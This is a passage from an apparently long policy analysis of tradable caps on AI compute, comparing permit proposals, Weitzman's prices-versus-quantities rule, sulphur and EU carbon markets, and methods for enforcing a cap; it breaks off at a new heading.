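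If the cap is meant to save electricity, the extra 0.6 units offset part of the saving. If it is meant to limit risk and the weights are accurate, the extra units are harmless, because the two firms together create the same risk as ten average units would have. But if the evaluators were too generous and A is really an average risk, with a true weight of 1, the total risk equals that of about 11.4 average units. The method also assumes that risk rises in proportion to compute. No fixed multiplier would fit a dangerous ability that appears only in models above a certain size.

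At a price of $34.5 million per unit, a good assessment that lowers A's weight from 1 to 0.8 saves it about $50 million on its 7.2 units. A developer might spend that much on better security and testing, as Christoph wants, or it might spend some of it on finding a lenient evaluator. Christoph compares the scheme with bank regulation, where the capital a bank must hold depends on how risky its assets are. He acknowledges that banking has the same trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement, but argues that imperfect pricing works better than none.

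Timing is a harder problem, which Christoph doesn't discuss. A developer needs its permits before or during training, but nobody can test the finished model until training ends. The regulator could base the weight on the developer's earlier models and its security practices, but these may be a poor guide to a model with new abilities. Or it could assign a provisional weight and correct it later. A run of four units at a provisional weight of 0.8 takes 3.2 permits. If tests then raise the weight to 1.25, the developer owes another 1.8 permits, or about $62 million, for compute it has already used. That would give the developer a strong motive to contest the tests or to make sure they found nothing.

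Christoph's article is a short outline and gives no figures for the threshold, the cap or the weights. He suggests that groups of countries, besides sharing the auction revenue, could accept one another's audits so that a developer would not have to pass the same inspection several times. He hopes this cooperation would give middle powers and poorer countries some influence over AI without requiring them to build their own industry. He also warns that the monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research.

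### A cap on running models

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal of January 2026 aims instead to cut the energy that AI uses and help small companies and universities compete. They would exempt training because they think a cap on all computing would be harsh and would damage research. Their cap applies to inference for consumers, which they regard as the main source of revenue and the larger source of emissions. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, so a scheme like this would leave roughly the other half uncapped.

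Companies above a certain level of computing would receive free "AI Allowances" each year, denominated in electrical power. The number for each company is

A = O × B × C

where O is its output, B the benchmark and C an assistance factor. Output here means the number of FLOPs the company uses. The benchmark is the power the regulator allows for each FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that runs on clean energy, or lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke last year's rules or abused a monopoly. If a company actually needs E watts for each FLOP, its allowances cover A/E FLOPs. (As with the megawatt permits discussed earlier, the unit would really have to be energy, not power.)

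To show that the scheme reduces computing, Bornstein and Bedi model a company that chooses how many FLOPs, x, to use in a year. More FLOPs reduce its model's errors, which they write as x^(−k), where a larger k means that errors fall faster. Each FLOP also costs an amount a. Without regulation the company picks the x that makes −x^(−k) − ax as large as possible, and the answer is

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

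Under the scheme the company can also buy or sell permission to use FLOPs at a price b. Any FLOP it uses is then one it can't sell, so a FLOP really costs it a + b, and the best choice becomes

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is greater than zero. With k = 1 and both a and b equal to 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.1. It sells any of its allocation it doesn't use, and if the allocation is large enough, it ends up better off than without the scheme.

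The algebra is correct, but the theorem shows only that a company uses less compute when the permit price goes up. It covers one company in one year, without banking, and takes the permit price as given. The model doesn't require permit purchases to equal sales. Suppose every company is identical and receives permits for 10 units. At the assumed price, each would want to use 7.1 and sell 2.9, but there would be no buyers, so the price would fall to zero and every company would go back to using 10. If each received permits for 8 units instead, the price would settle at about 0.0056 and each would use 8. The total number of permits therefore determines how much computing takes place.

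The model also doesn't let the company become more efficient. Because k and a are constants, the company can reduce its FLOPs only by accepting more errors. The equations therefore don't show that a price on computing would encourage better methods, though Bornstein and Bedi may well be right that it would, as they believe export controls did for DeepSeek.

Their allocation formula causes a more serious problem. The theorem assumes that a company's allocation is fixed, but under the formula it rises with output, which here means the same FLOPs the scheme is meant to reduce. Suppose the regulator bases allowances on current use. A company that exactly meets the benchmark, with an assistance factor of 1, receives permits for every FLOP it uses. Any extra FLOP is therefore covered too, so in the example above the company goes back to 10 units. A company efficient enough to receive permits for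 1.2 FLOPs for each one it uses would expand to about 11.2 units, more than it would use with no scheme. A company that receives permits for only 0.8 would cut back, but only to 9.1.

Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years, which would soften this effect by making a company wait for the extra permits. The company would still receive them eventually, so its incentive to use fewer FLOPs would be weaker than the theorem implies.

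The total number of allowances isn't fixed either. If two companies each have an output of 100, and the benchmark and the assistance factors are all 1, the government issues 200 allowances. If both double their output, it issues 400. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall every year as companies improve, but if it fell by 20 percent while output rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, the number of allowances would still roughly double. To keep the total fixed, the government would have to scale every allocation down by the same factor, which their formula doesn't do. They distinguish cap-and-trade, where the total is fixed, from credit programmes, where firms earn credits for beating a baseline and the total can grow with the industry. By that definition, their scheme is closer to a credit programme.

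Counting output in FLOPs also discourages better software. A company that halved the FLOPs it used to answer the same questions would need half as many allowances, but it would also receive half as many, so any surplus it had to sell would halve too. The formula does reward hardware that uses less power per operation. The largest companies tend to get the newest chips first, so they are likely to have most of the surplus. A start-up with a hundredth of a leader's output would have little to sell even if it were just as efficient. Measuring output in answers or tokens would reward better software, but those units have the problems described in the previous section.

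### Permits to build chips and robots

Plan A is far more ambitious than the other two proposals. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. In it, the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, until 2040. The group describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Six people wrote the scenario, including Thomas Larsen, who led the work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of them put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent.

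The permits appear after the two governments reach their agreement and most other countries join. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, in which countries confine industry that runs on AI to special economic zones, where inspectors can watch it closely, and cap the total production of robots and compute. Permits to build either are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". A permit therefore applies when a machine is built, not each time someone uses it.

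The cap lets production grow fourfold each year, which is faster than compute capacity has been growing, so it wouldn't limit production today. It limits production in the scenario because AI systems and robots are by then building more robots and chip factories, and would expand even faster without the cap. In a summary of a podcast on the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, but they may mean growth of the whole economy.

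Most of the permit revenue goes to the public. Hamamoto reports that every American adult receives a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 in 2032, rising to about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the first payment would cost about $12 trillion, or about two-fifths of the country's output in 2025. The scenario's sums are at least consistent with one another. It caps American robots at 80 million in 2032, with permits at around $200,000 each. If the number of robots had quadrupled that year, 60 million would be new, and their permits alone would bring in $12 trillion.

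By the same arithmetic, the dividend for 2035 would cost about $270 trillion a year, roughly nine times the present American economy. The dividend depends entirely on the growth that the scenario assumes, including a rise of about 50 percent in American output in 2032 alone. Hamamoto notes that the authors described the figures from their economic model as uncertain and said they were confident only of the broad picture. People outside the United States would receive much less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors call this a concession to political reality and don't claim that it is fair. Christoph would send at least some of the money to countries without an AI industry.

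Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the British government, objects that under Plan A a small elite would cap the world's computing and create "state-administered scarcity rents". He doubts that output will grow by anything like 50 percent in 2032, and he compares capping compute to spread AI more widely with using rent control to supply housing. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that private companies would go on developing AI, that regulators would have to publish their evidence, and that the American government already has the legal power to commandeer an AI company. It denies that the plan proposes a central planner or nationalisation.

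Their answer to the passage about rents deals with who would hold power and barely discusses the rents. A scarcity rent is the extra amount people will pay for something because its supply is limited, and any binding cap creates one. In the two-firm example, the rent is 400 (ten permits at a price of 40). If the government gives the permits away, the firms keep the rent. Plan A's auction passes it to the public instead, which is easier to defend but also gives voters a financial stake in the size of the cap.

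That could go wrong in the two-firm example, where auction revenue peaks at about 403 when the government issues 11 permits. If new evidence showed that only 5 units of compute were safe, cutting the cap to 5 would reduce revenue to about 283. If it showed that 15 units were safe, raising the cap to 15 would reduce revenue to 350. People who lived on the dividend would have a reason to resist either change. In Plan A, most adults would eventually depend on the dividend, because employment falls to 17 percent by 2038 in that scenario.

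### Permits as a tax and a basic income

Growiec and colleagues examine the permits only as a way to share income. They treat Plan A as a tax on capital combined with a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone. The two-firm example shows why permits resemble a tax. If the government charged 40 per unit of compute instead of issuing permits, A would still use 6 units, B would still use 4, and the government would still collect 400. The tax and the cap would produce different results if demand changed, because a tax fixes the price and a cap fixes the quantity.

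The model divides the economy into physical capital (including chips and robots), human mental work, and AI software. Production requires both physical capital and instructions for it, which can come from people or software. As long as some essential tasks need people, wages keep a share of total income. Once AI can do every essential task, software can spread to whatever hardware exists. Hardware then becomes the scarce input and its share of income approaches 100 percent, so how rich people are depends on how much hardware they own.

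Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of incomes relative to the average. In a fully automated economy, the variance that remains after tax is proportional to (1 − τ)², where τ is the tax rate on capital income. If residents owned all the capital and the government paid out all the revenue in equal shares, a 50 percent tax would cut the variance to a quarter and halve the typical gap between a person's income and the average. Growiec and colleagues expect permits to work the same way, both before and after full automation. By contrast, they expect a tax on AI services, such as a charge on each token, to lose its effect over time because software's share of income shrinks toward zero.

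Permits would be harder to avoid than an ordinary capital tax. An owner can move profits abroad or understate what a machine earns, but under Plan A the owner must pay before the machine exists, in a zone that inspectors monitor. However, a small group would still own the chips and robots, while everyone else lived on a payment from the government. Growiec and colleagues compare a basic income of this kind with universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a share of the capital itself. They find that only universal basic capital reduces inequality of ownership as well as of income. They also expect capital owners to have a reason to lobby against a basic income that keeps pace with their profits.

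Growiec and colleagues deliberately keep the comparison simple by leaving out how markets set prices and how much people choose to save, so their model indicates the direction of each policy's effect but not its size. The model also assumes that humans stay in control of AI, whereas Plan A was motivated by doubt that they will.

The analogy with a capital tax is weakest on timing. Growiec and colleagues say that the dividend would follow permit revenue and therefore total income from capital. But a capital tax raises money every year that a machine earns income, while a building permit raises money only once. If construction slowed, permit revenue would fall at once, even if existing machines kept earning as much. The government would also get nothing from permit resales unless it taxed them. Firms that built their data centres before the cap would have paid for no permits, yet the limit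 on new construction would let them charge more for the machines they already owned. To collect any of that windfall, the government would need an annual fee on existing hardware or a tax on the income from it.

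## When does a tradable cap work better than a tax or a licence?

A tax of $40 million per unit of compute and a cap of ten permits gave the same result in the two-firm example because the government knew what compute was worth to each firm. A real government would have to guess, and a wrong guess would change total compute under a tax but only the permit price under a cap. Economists have a standard rule for choosing which of these errors to risk. Taxes and caps on compute are still proposals, but sulphur and carbon markets have tested caps in practice.

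### Prices against quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out the rule for a regulator who wants more of some good thing, such as clean air. For compute, the good thing is restraint, meaning compute that firms could profitably use but don't. Let q be the units of restraint, B(q) the harm that restraint prevents, and C(q) the profit that firms give up. On average, a tax does better than a cap by

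Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

- C″ is the slope of marginal cost. It shows how much more each unit of restraint costs than the one before, and it is positive.
- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit. It is negative because each further unit of restraint prevents less harm than the one before. If harm rises steeply as firms compute more, B″ is large in size.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, or the average squared gap between its estimate and the truth.

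The tax works better when Δ is positive, and the cap works better when Δ is negative. The sign depends only on whether B″ or C″ is larger in absolute value.

The formula combines a saving and a loss. If restraint costs firms more than the regulator expected, they restrain less under a tax, and this flexibility saves σ²/(2C″) on average. But it also makes total compute unpredictable. When harm rises faster as compute grows, a few extra units add more harm than the same number fewer would prevent. The average loss is σ²/(2C″²) times the size of B″.

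The two firms from the last section use 22 units without regulation, and each unit they give up costs them $3.33 million more than the last, so C″ is 3.33. Suppose a unit of compute is worth $10 million more or less than the regulator estimated, with equal probability, so σ² is 100. Under a tax of $40 million per unit, the firms use 13 units if compute is worth more and 7 if it is worth less. Under the cap they use 10 in both cases, and the permit price is $50 million if compute is worth more and $30 million if it is worth less.

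Assume also that at 10 units the next unit of compute does $40 million of harm, so the regulator's target is right on average. If marginal harm rises by only $1 million per unit, B″ is −1 and

Δ = 100 × (−1 + 3.33)/(2 × 3.33²) = 10.5

The tax is better by $10.5 million. When compute is worth more than expected, the three extra units earn the firms $135 million and do $124.5 million of harm. But if marginal harm rises by $10 million per unit, those three units do $165 million of harm, and

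Δ = 100 × (−10 + 3.33)/(2 × 3.33²) = −30

The cap is then better by $30 million.

The rule assumes that errors about cost are unrelated to errors about harm. Weitzman shows that the case for a cap improves if the two rise together, and with AI they might. A breakthrough that made compute more valuable to developers could also make it more dangerous, and under a tax firms would use more compute just as the danger grew. In the example with slowly rising harm, the tax loses all its advantage if news that adds $10 million to the value of each unit also adds $3.5 million to the harm it does. A cap could therefore be the better choice even without a sharp danger threshold.

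### Does AI risk suit a cap?

Weitzman's clearest cases for fixing a quantity involve thresholds, such as the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. AI might be similar if dangerous capabilities appear past a certain amount of compute. Suppose everyone knows that harm becomes enormous once total use passes 10 units. A cap of 10 permits would prevent that. A tax would have to be $50 million per unit to be equally safe, because compute might turn out to be worth more than expected. If it turned out to be worth less, the tax would make firms cut their use to 4 units and lose $240 million of benefit with no gain in safety. Since this would happen half the time, the safe tax costs $120 million more than the cap on average.

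Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, though, and great uncertainty about its location weakens the case for a cap, unless the government is willing to pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes. Suppose a disaster would cost $800 million and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 units. Each extra unit then adds a 5 percent chance of disaster, or $40 million of expected harm, however much compute the firms already use. Because marginal harm is constant, the tax does better than the cap by $15 million.

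The threshold may also apply to a single training run rather than to total compute. Sammet and Wale propose a tax on training large models, and a reader commenting on their post explains why the analogy with carbon is weak. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so each can pay in proportion, but one training run that produces a dangerous model could do more harm than a thousand ordinary runs together. A cap on total compute controls that risk only indirectly.

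Carbon dioxide is closer to the flat case because the accumulated stock does the damage. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of that stock, so the research strongly favours a carbon tax. This counts against Bornstein and Bedi's choice of a cap, since one of their main aims is to cut emissions. A cap meant to prevent dangerous training runs has a better theoretical case, provided it also limits the size of each run. The government could also combine a tax with a floor and a ceiling on quantity. Weitzman notes that this must do at least as well as a pure tax or a pure cap, because each is a special case of the combination.

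### Compute is not harm

Critics object that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

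The best reply is that a regulator can use compute to decide where to look first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, followed by capability tests. This works well for reporting and testing, where a false alarm takes up some of a harmless developer's staff time. The objection is much more serious for a cap, because a harmless run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still need a $40 million permit. Christoph's risk weights could lower that cost, but a small and dangerous model would still need few permits or none.

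### Concentration and hoarding

Trading moves permits to whoever will pay most, which may be the developer closest to a dangerous model. Suppose a run becomes dangerous at 8 units of compute. In the original example, A buys 6 permits and stays below this. If a breakthrough then makes each unit worth $30 million more to A, it buys 2 more permits from B and reaches 8 units, even though total compute is still 10 units.

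In theory, tradable permits work best when a unit of compute does the same harm whoever uses it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's comparison, finds that tradable permits are never the best instrument when the benefits of controlling each good are independent. If the danger from each firm depends only on its own compute, each firm's restraint counts as a separate good. Fixed limits for each firm, or a tax, would then do better than letting the firms trade.

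The limit on one firm's permits mentioned in the last section can be a cheap remedy. If the government limited A to seven permits after the breakthrough, the two firms together would lose only $7.5 million of benefit. The regulator would have to count subsidiaries and partners as one firm, and it would need to know roughly how many permits one firm can hold before the danger begins.

A large firm might also buy permits to keep them from competitors. If A bought all ten, the last four would add only $80 million to its direct benefit, but they are worth $200 million to B. A would outbid B only if shutting B out earned A at least another $120 million. A leading AI company might well pay that extra $120 million to protect a much larger market.

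Permits add no risk until someone uses them, so hoarding mainly harms competition at first. Permits that expire each year would prevent the later jump in compute that banking allows. Expiry may also have little downside, since in Weitzman's 2018 model a fixed tax or a fixed annual cap always does better than letting firms save and borrow permits. But his model has only two periods and assumes that firms know their future costs before the regulator does. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* recommends banking for pollutants that accumulate, so the rule might differ for a scheme aimed at carbon emissions.

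### Moving abroad

A national cap can fail completely if firms leave. Suppose B moves its computing to a country without a cap and goes back to using 12 units. A is now the only buyer of permits at home, so the permit price falls to zero and A uses all ten. World use returns to its uncapped level of 22 units. Under a tax of $40 million per unit, A would still use only 6 units and the world total would be 18. A government with a cap could get the same result by cancelling four permits when B left, but it would have to act quickly and know that B had really moved.

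The incentive to move abroad could be considerable. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s running at 40 percent of rated speed costs about $163 million at the March 2026 contract rent of $2.35 per chip per hour. A $40 million permit would add about a quarter to that bill. Giving firms free permits that they lose if they leave would reduce the incentive. So would a charge on AI services sold to domestic customers, wherever the seller's computers are. But a charge on sales would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model abroad, so controlling that risk probably requires an agreement among the countries with the most chips.

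*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that, without such an agreement, each government should apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits if the uncertainties in different places are independent. A country that would suffer only a small part of the worldwide harm has a flatter benefit curve than the world's. By this logic, it would more often choose a tax, even if a cap were better for the world.

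### Better algorithms loosen the cap

A cap set in FLOP weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after two years developers need a ninth as many FLOP to get the same result.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts it at roughly two to six times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times over ten years. The table converts these totals into annual rates, assuming both cover the same ten years. The last column shows how far the government would have to cut a ten-permit cap after two years to keep the cap's effect on capability unchanged.

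| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain after two years | Permits needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.25 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Earlier ten-year estimate | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Threefold example | 3 | 9 | 1.1 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6 | 36 | 0.3 |

These averages include large jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that most language models now use. It also finds that the gains depend on scale. For models that perform as well as a transformer trained with only 10¹⁵ FLOP, the total gain was about 7.9 times, so a single rate for all models would be misleading.

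Other methods can't yet settle whether progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models of similar capability and looks for those that used less compute than any earlier model in their group. Its data include too few models of very different sizes to test this.

A fixed cap would still slow development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. With a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year without a cap and threefold under a cap that holds compute constant. If the biggest algorithmic gains need large training runs, a tight cap might slow algorithmic progress as well. However, scarce compute could also push developers to look harder for efficiency gains, as it may have done at DeepSeek.

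To keep capability steady, the government would have to cut the cap by at least half each year, even at the lowest rate in the table. Regular updating has some theoretical support. Pizer and Prest's *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* shows that a government that keeps updating a cap on tradable permits can reach the best possible outcome in every period, because firms trade on what they expect the permits to be worth later. This result assumes the government pursues the public's net benefit, but real governments also respond to industry pressure and the need for revenue. A compute tax would have the same problem, since each taxed FLOP would also yield more capability every year.

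### What happened in real permit markets?

The US market in sulphur dioxide permits became the model for many later schemes. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how Congress created the market in 1990 to reduce acid rain from coal-fired power stations. It covered the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995, and from 2000 it limited about 3,200 units to a total of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Power-station emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal-fired generation grew by 25 percent. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons.

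The government gave the permits away, required continuous monitoring and charged $2,000 for each ton emitted without a permit. Compliance was nearly 100 percent. Studies estimate that the market cut costs by 15 to 90 percent compared with more rigid rules. The range is wide because the studies assume different alternatives and cover different years.

The programme was also lucky that earlier deregulation of the railways had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the east. It was lucky in its benefits too, which came mostly from better human health and not from the healthier lakes and forests that Congress had wanted. Later studies put the annual benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion and the annual costs at only $0.5 billion to $2 billion, so a tighter cap would probably have been worthwhile. But the programme had no way to adjust the cap when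 permits turned out to be cheap. Later court decisions and new regulations led to the virtual collapse of the market.

Continuous monitoring is the feature that would transfer most easily to compute, although a meter on a chip measures only an input, not the harmful output that a chimney meter measures. The low-cost ways of complying would transfer less well. Power stations that switched to cleaner coal emitted less sulphur, but a developer that switches to a better algorithm may need fewer permits to build the same dangerous model.

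Some critics feared that emissions trading would create local "hot spots" of pollution, but Schmalensee and Stavins report that it created no significant ones. This finding is less reassuring for compute, because a power station can burn only so much coal, while a developer can keep adding chips to a run.

If a government issues too many permits, their price can collapse, as it did in the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005. The European Commission had no accurate emissions figures when countries planned their first allocations, according to EDF, an environmental group, and IETA, a trade association for emissions trading (2013). In spring 2006 several countries reported that their 2005 emissions were well below expectations. The permit price fell from €30 a tonne on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May (IEMA, *Commission reassures on carbon price crash*, 2006). It recovered a little, but by mid-2007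 it was close to zero.

Another surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis. Firms carried 1.75 billion unused permits into 2013, more than an average year's emissions since then. Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*, reports that permit prices were well below €10 in 2015, when the EU decided to create a Market Stability Reserve. The reserve, which holds permits that the EU withholds from auction, began operating in 2019.

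The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out how the reserve works:

- If more than 1,096 million permits are in circulation, the EU withholds 24 percent of that number from auctions over the following year.
- If the number is between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds the excess over 833 million.
- If the number is below 400 million, it releases 100 million permits for auction.

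About 1,023 million permits were in circulation at the end of 2025, so the EU will withhold about 190 million over the twelve months from September 2026. It has also been cancelling any permits in the reserve above 400 million. By the end of 2024 it had cancelled 3.2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*.

In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop these cancellations, and in July it proposed a cap that would fall more slowly after 2030. *EU ETS review* (2026), by the climate campaign group Sandbag, estimates that the combined changes would leave a surplus of 1.54 billion permits in 2040 if emissions fell in line with the EU's 85 percent target. That surplus would be 5.6 times that year's emissions. Sandbag thinks it more likely that cheap permits would cause the EU to miss the target.

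Like the EU, a compute regulator would lack reliable data when it set the first cap, and its industry would be growing much faster. It could copy the automatic rule of the EU's Market Stability Reserve, but it would have to act sooner than the EU, which started the reserve eleven years after the financial crisis. Even if algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, each permitted FLOP would do about 2,000 times as much after that long. To offset that doubling, a compute cap would have to halve every year. The EU's carbon cap currently falls each year by 4.4 percent of a fixed baseline, and the Commission already wants to slow the decline, so a compute cap would need much stronger political support.

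### Taxes, licences and rules for developers

The main alternatives control different things and fail in different ways.

| Instrument | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tradable cap | Total compute | One firm may buy enough permits for a dangerous run |
| Compute or data tax | The price of compute | A rich developer can pay and carry on |
| Licence above a threshold | Each large training run | Capable models may stay below the threshold |
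| Entity-based rules | The conduct of large developers | Small developers fall outside |

A tax is the easiest of the three to run if the government already meters what it taxes. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposal to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. An H100 that draws 1.25 kilowatts with its supporting equipment would pay about 6.5 cents an hour, less than 3 percent of its $2.35 hourly rent. The tax would raise money but would hardly change what developers do. Bornstein and Bedi object that it would also charge the same rate for clean and dirty power and encourage firms to move.

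Bornstein and Bedi also describe a deposit that a developer would pay in advance and get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. This links the payment more closely to harm than a tax on FLOP does, but it would not help much after a catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed any deposit.

Sammet and Wale would tax training based on a model's parameter count and the amount and type of data. In their simplest example, the tax is the number of parameters times the number of bytes times a fixed rate. They set the rate so that the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would be $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of the training run. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this "data tax" is nearly a tax on FLOP, as long as the developer uses each piece of data only once.

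Sammet and Wale prefer a tax rate that rises in proportion to size, so that a developer gains nothing by splitting its data into smaller batches. Such a tax could also remain prohibitive after some algorithmic progress. If a new method halved the parameters needed for a dangerous model, a $1 trillion tax would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. If the rate instead rose very steeply near the expected danger point, the same method might cut the tax by a factor of a million. Sammet and Wale accept that the government would have to keep adjusting the rate and that companies with existing large models would have an advantage over newcomers.

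A licence would require a developer to get approval before starting any run above a threshold. It suits a danger that comes from single runs better than a tradable cap does, because a developer that was refused could not buy permission instead. It would not limit the total number of runs, and officials would have to judge each application. Compute thresholds in current law mostly do not require approval. SB 1047 would not have required it either, but it would have required safety plans and reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

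A tradable cap would also give firms more reason to dispute the counting rules discussed earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the training total should include failed experiments and the compute used to run a model that keeps learning after release. A licensing office needs precise answers only for runs near its threshold, but under a tradable cap every answer would change how many permits each firm had to buy.

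Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their rules would apply to any developer whose annual spending on AI research or compute passed a certain level, which they expect would cover five to ten American firms. These firms could have to protect secret algorithms and watch for sabotage by employees, and a FLOP count would not reveal problems in either area. The rules would still apply when a covered company released a small but capable model like o1-mini.

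A spending trigger would miss a new developer that builds something dangerous on a small budget, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other rules would still have a role. The trigger is also partly a compute threshold, measured in dollars per company rather than FLOP per model, so firms could try to split their spending among affiliates. Entity-based rules could include a limit on the size of any single run, which would deal with the concentration problem without creating a market. A government that also wanted to slow the growth of AI as a whole would still need a cap or a tax on total compute.

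## How could a cap be enforced, at home and between rival states?

To enforce a cap, a regulator must know how much compute each firm uses and make cheating unprofitable. Governments already control exports of advanced chips, and cloud companies record how their customers use them. No government uses these records to police tradable permits, but a national scheme could start with them. An agreement between rival states would need better evidence, and most of the technology for gathering it exists only as designs.

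### From issue to surrender

Suppose developer A buys one permit for 10²⁶ FLOP and plans a single run of that size on 20,000 H100s. At 40 percent of rated speed, the run takes 69 million H100-hours, or about 145 days. The chips and the equipment around them use about 87 gigawatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling. The regulator can check A's report against each of these numbers.

| Step | Question for the regulator | Evidence |
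|---|---|---|
| Issue | Who owns enough chips to need permits? | Chip registry |
| Trade | Who holds each permit? | Permit registry, identity checks |
| Start of the run | Are A's chips where A says they are? | Location checks, inspection |
| During the run | How much work are the chips doing? | Cloud bills, power data, on-chip meters |
| Surrender | Has A reported all its compute? | Training logs, audits |

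A chip registry would number every advanced chip and record its owners from the factory to the scrapyard. Ansari compares it to nuclear inspectors' records of radioactive material. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so registering new chips should be fairly easy. Tracing chips already sold would be harder.

A server at a known place could check roughly where a chip is, though not what it is computing, by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that checking chips worldwide this way would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

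If A rents its machines, the cloud company's bill should show about 69 million hours. If A owns them, there is no outside bill, and the regulator has to rely more on the electricity meter. If the meter shows 130 GWh instead of 87, the reading alone can't show whether A's chips ran at 27 percent of rated speed instead of 40 or A used them for a second run half as large.

The regulator could put the burden of proof on A. At full rated speed, 20,000 H100s could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days, so A would owe 2.5 permits unless it could prove a lower figure from its logs. A firm with poor records would in effect buy permits by the accelerator-hour, with all the distortions of that unit, but would have a strong reason to keep better records.

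Software can often distinguish training from other work by patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work. Even without disguise, the software would raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large jobs are undeclared training runs, and the software classifies each kind of job correctly 95 percent of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs and about 50 harmless jobs. A regulator could use such alarms to choose whom to audit, but not to impose fines.

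At the end of the period, an auditor would examine A's training logs. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. The auditor repeats a few short stretches of training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. This can confirm that the declared run happened as A described it, but to rule out undeclared runs, the auditor also has to account for all of A's chips.

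### How large must the penalty be?

Under the deterrence condition given earlier, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. At a permit price of $40 million and a 10 percent chance of an audit, the penalty per missing permit must exceed $400 million if every audit finds the missing compute, or $800 million if only half do.

Keeping records for longer is a cheap way to raise the chance of detection. If firms have to keep their logs for five years, and each annual audit covers all the stored logs, the chance of catching a violation rises from 10 to about 41 percent, and the necessary penalty falls to about $98 million. If the chance of detection were 95 percent, a penalty of $42 million would be enough. Power stations in the US sulphur market were monitored continuously, which probably helps explain why a fixed fine produced nearly complete compliance.

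Very large fines have little effect on firms that can't pay them. For example, a start-up with $500 million in assets saves $80 million by skipping two permits. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, its expected loss is at most $50 million, so it gains by cheating however large the fine is. The regulator would need another kind of penalty, such as a ban on renting compute. Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their rules, but a suspension doesn't affect a firm that owns its machines.

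The gain from cheating can also be much larger than the price of a permit. A firm that cheats when it could have bought a permit saves only the permit's price, but a firm that exceeds a limit on single runs, which no permit can lift, gains the whole value of the run. That could be billions of dollars if the run produces the leading model. To prevent such a run, the regulator has to detect it early or rely on hardware that blocks it.

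### Which methods are ready?

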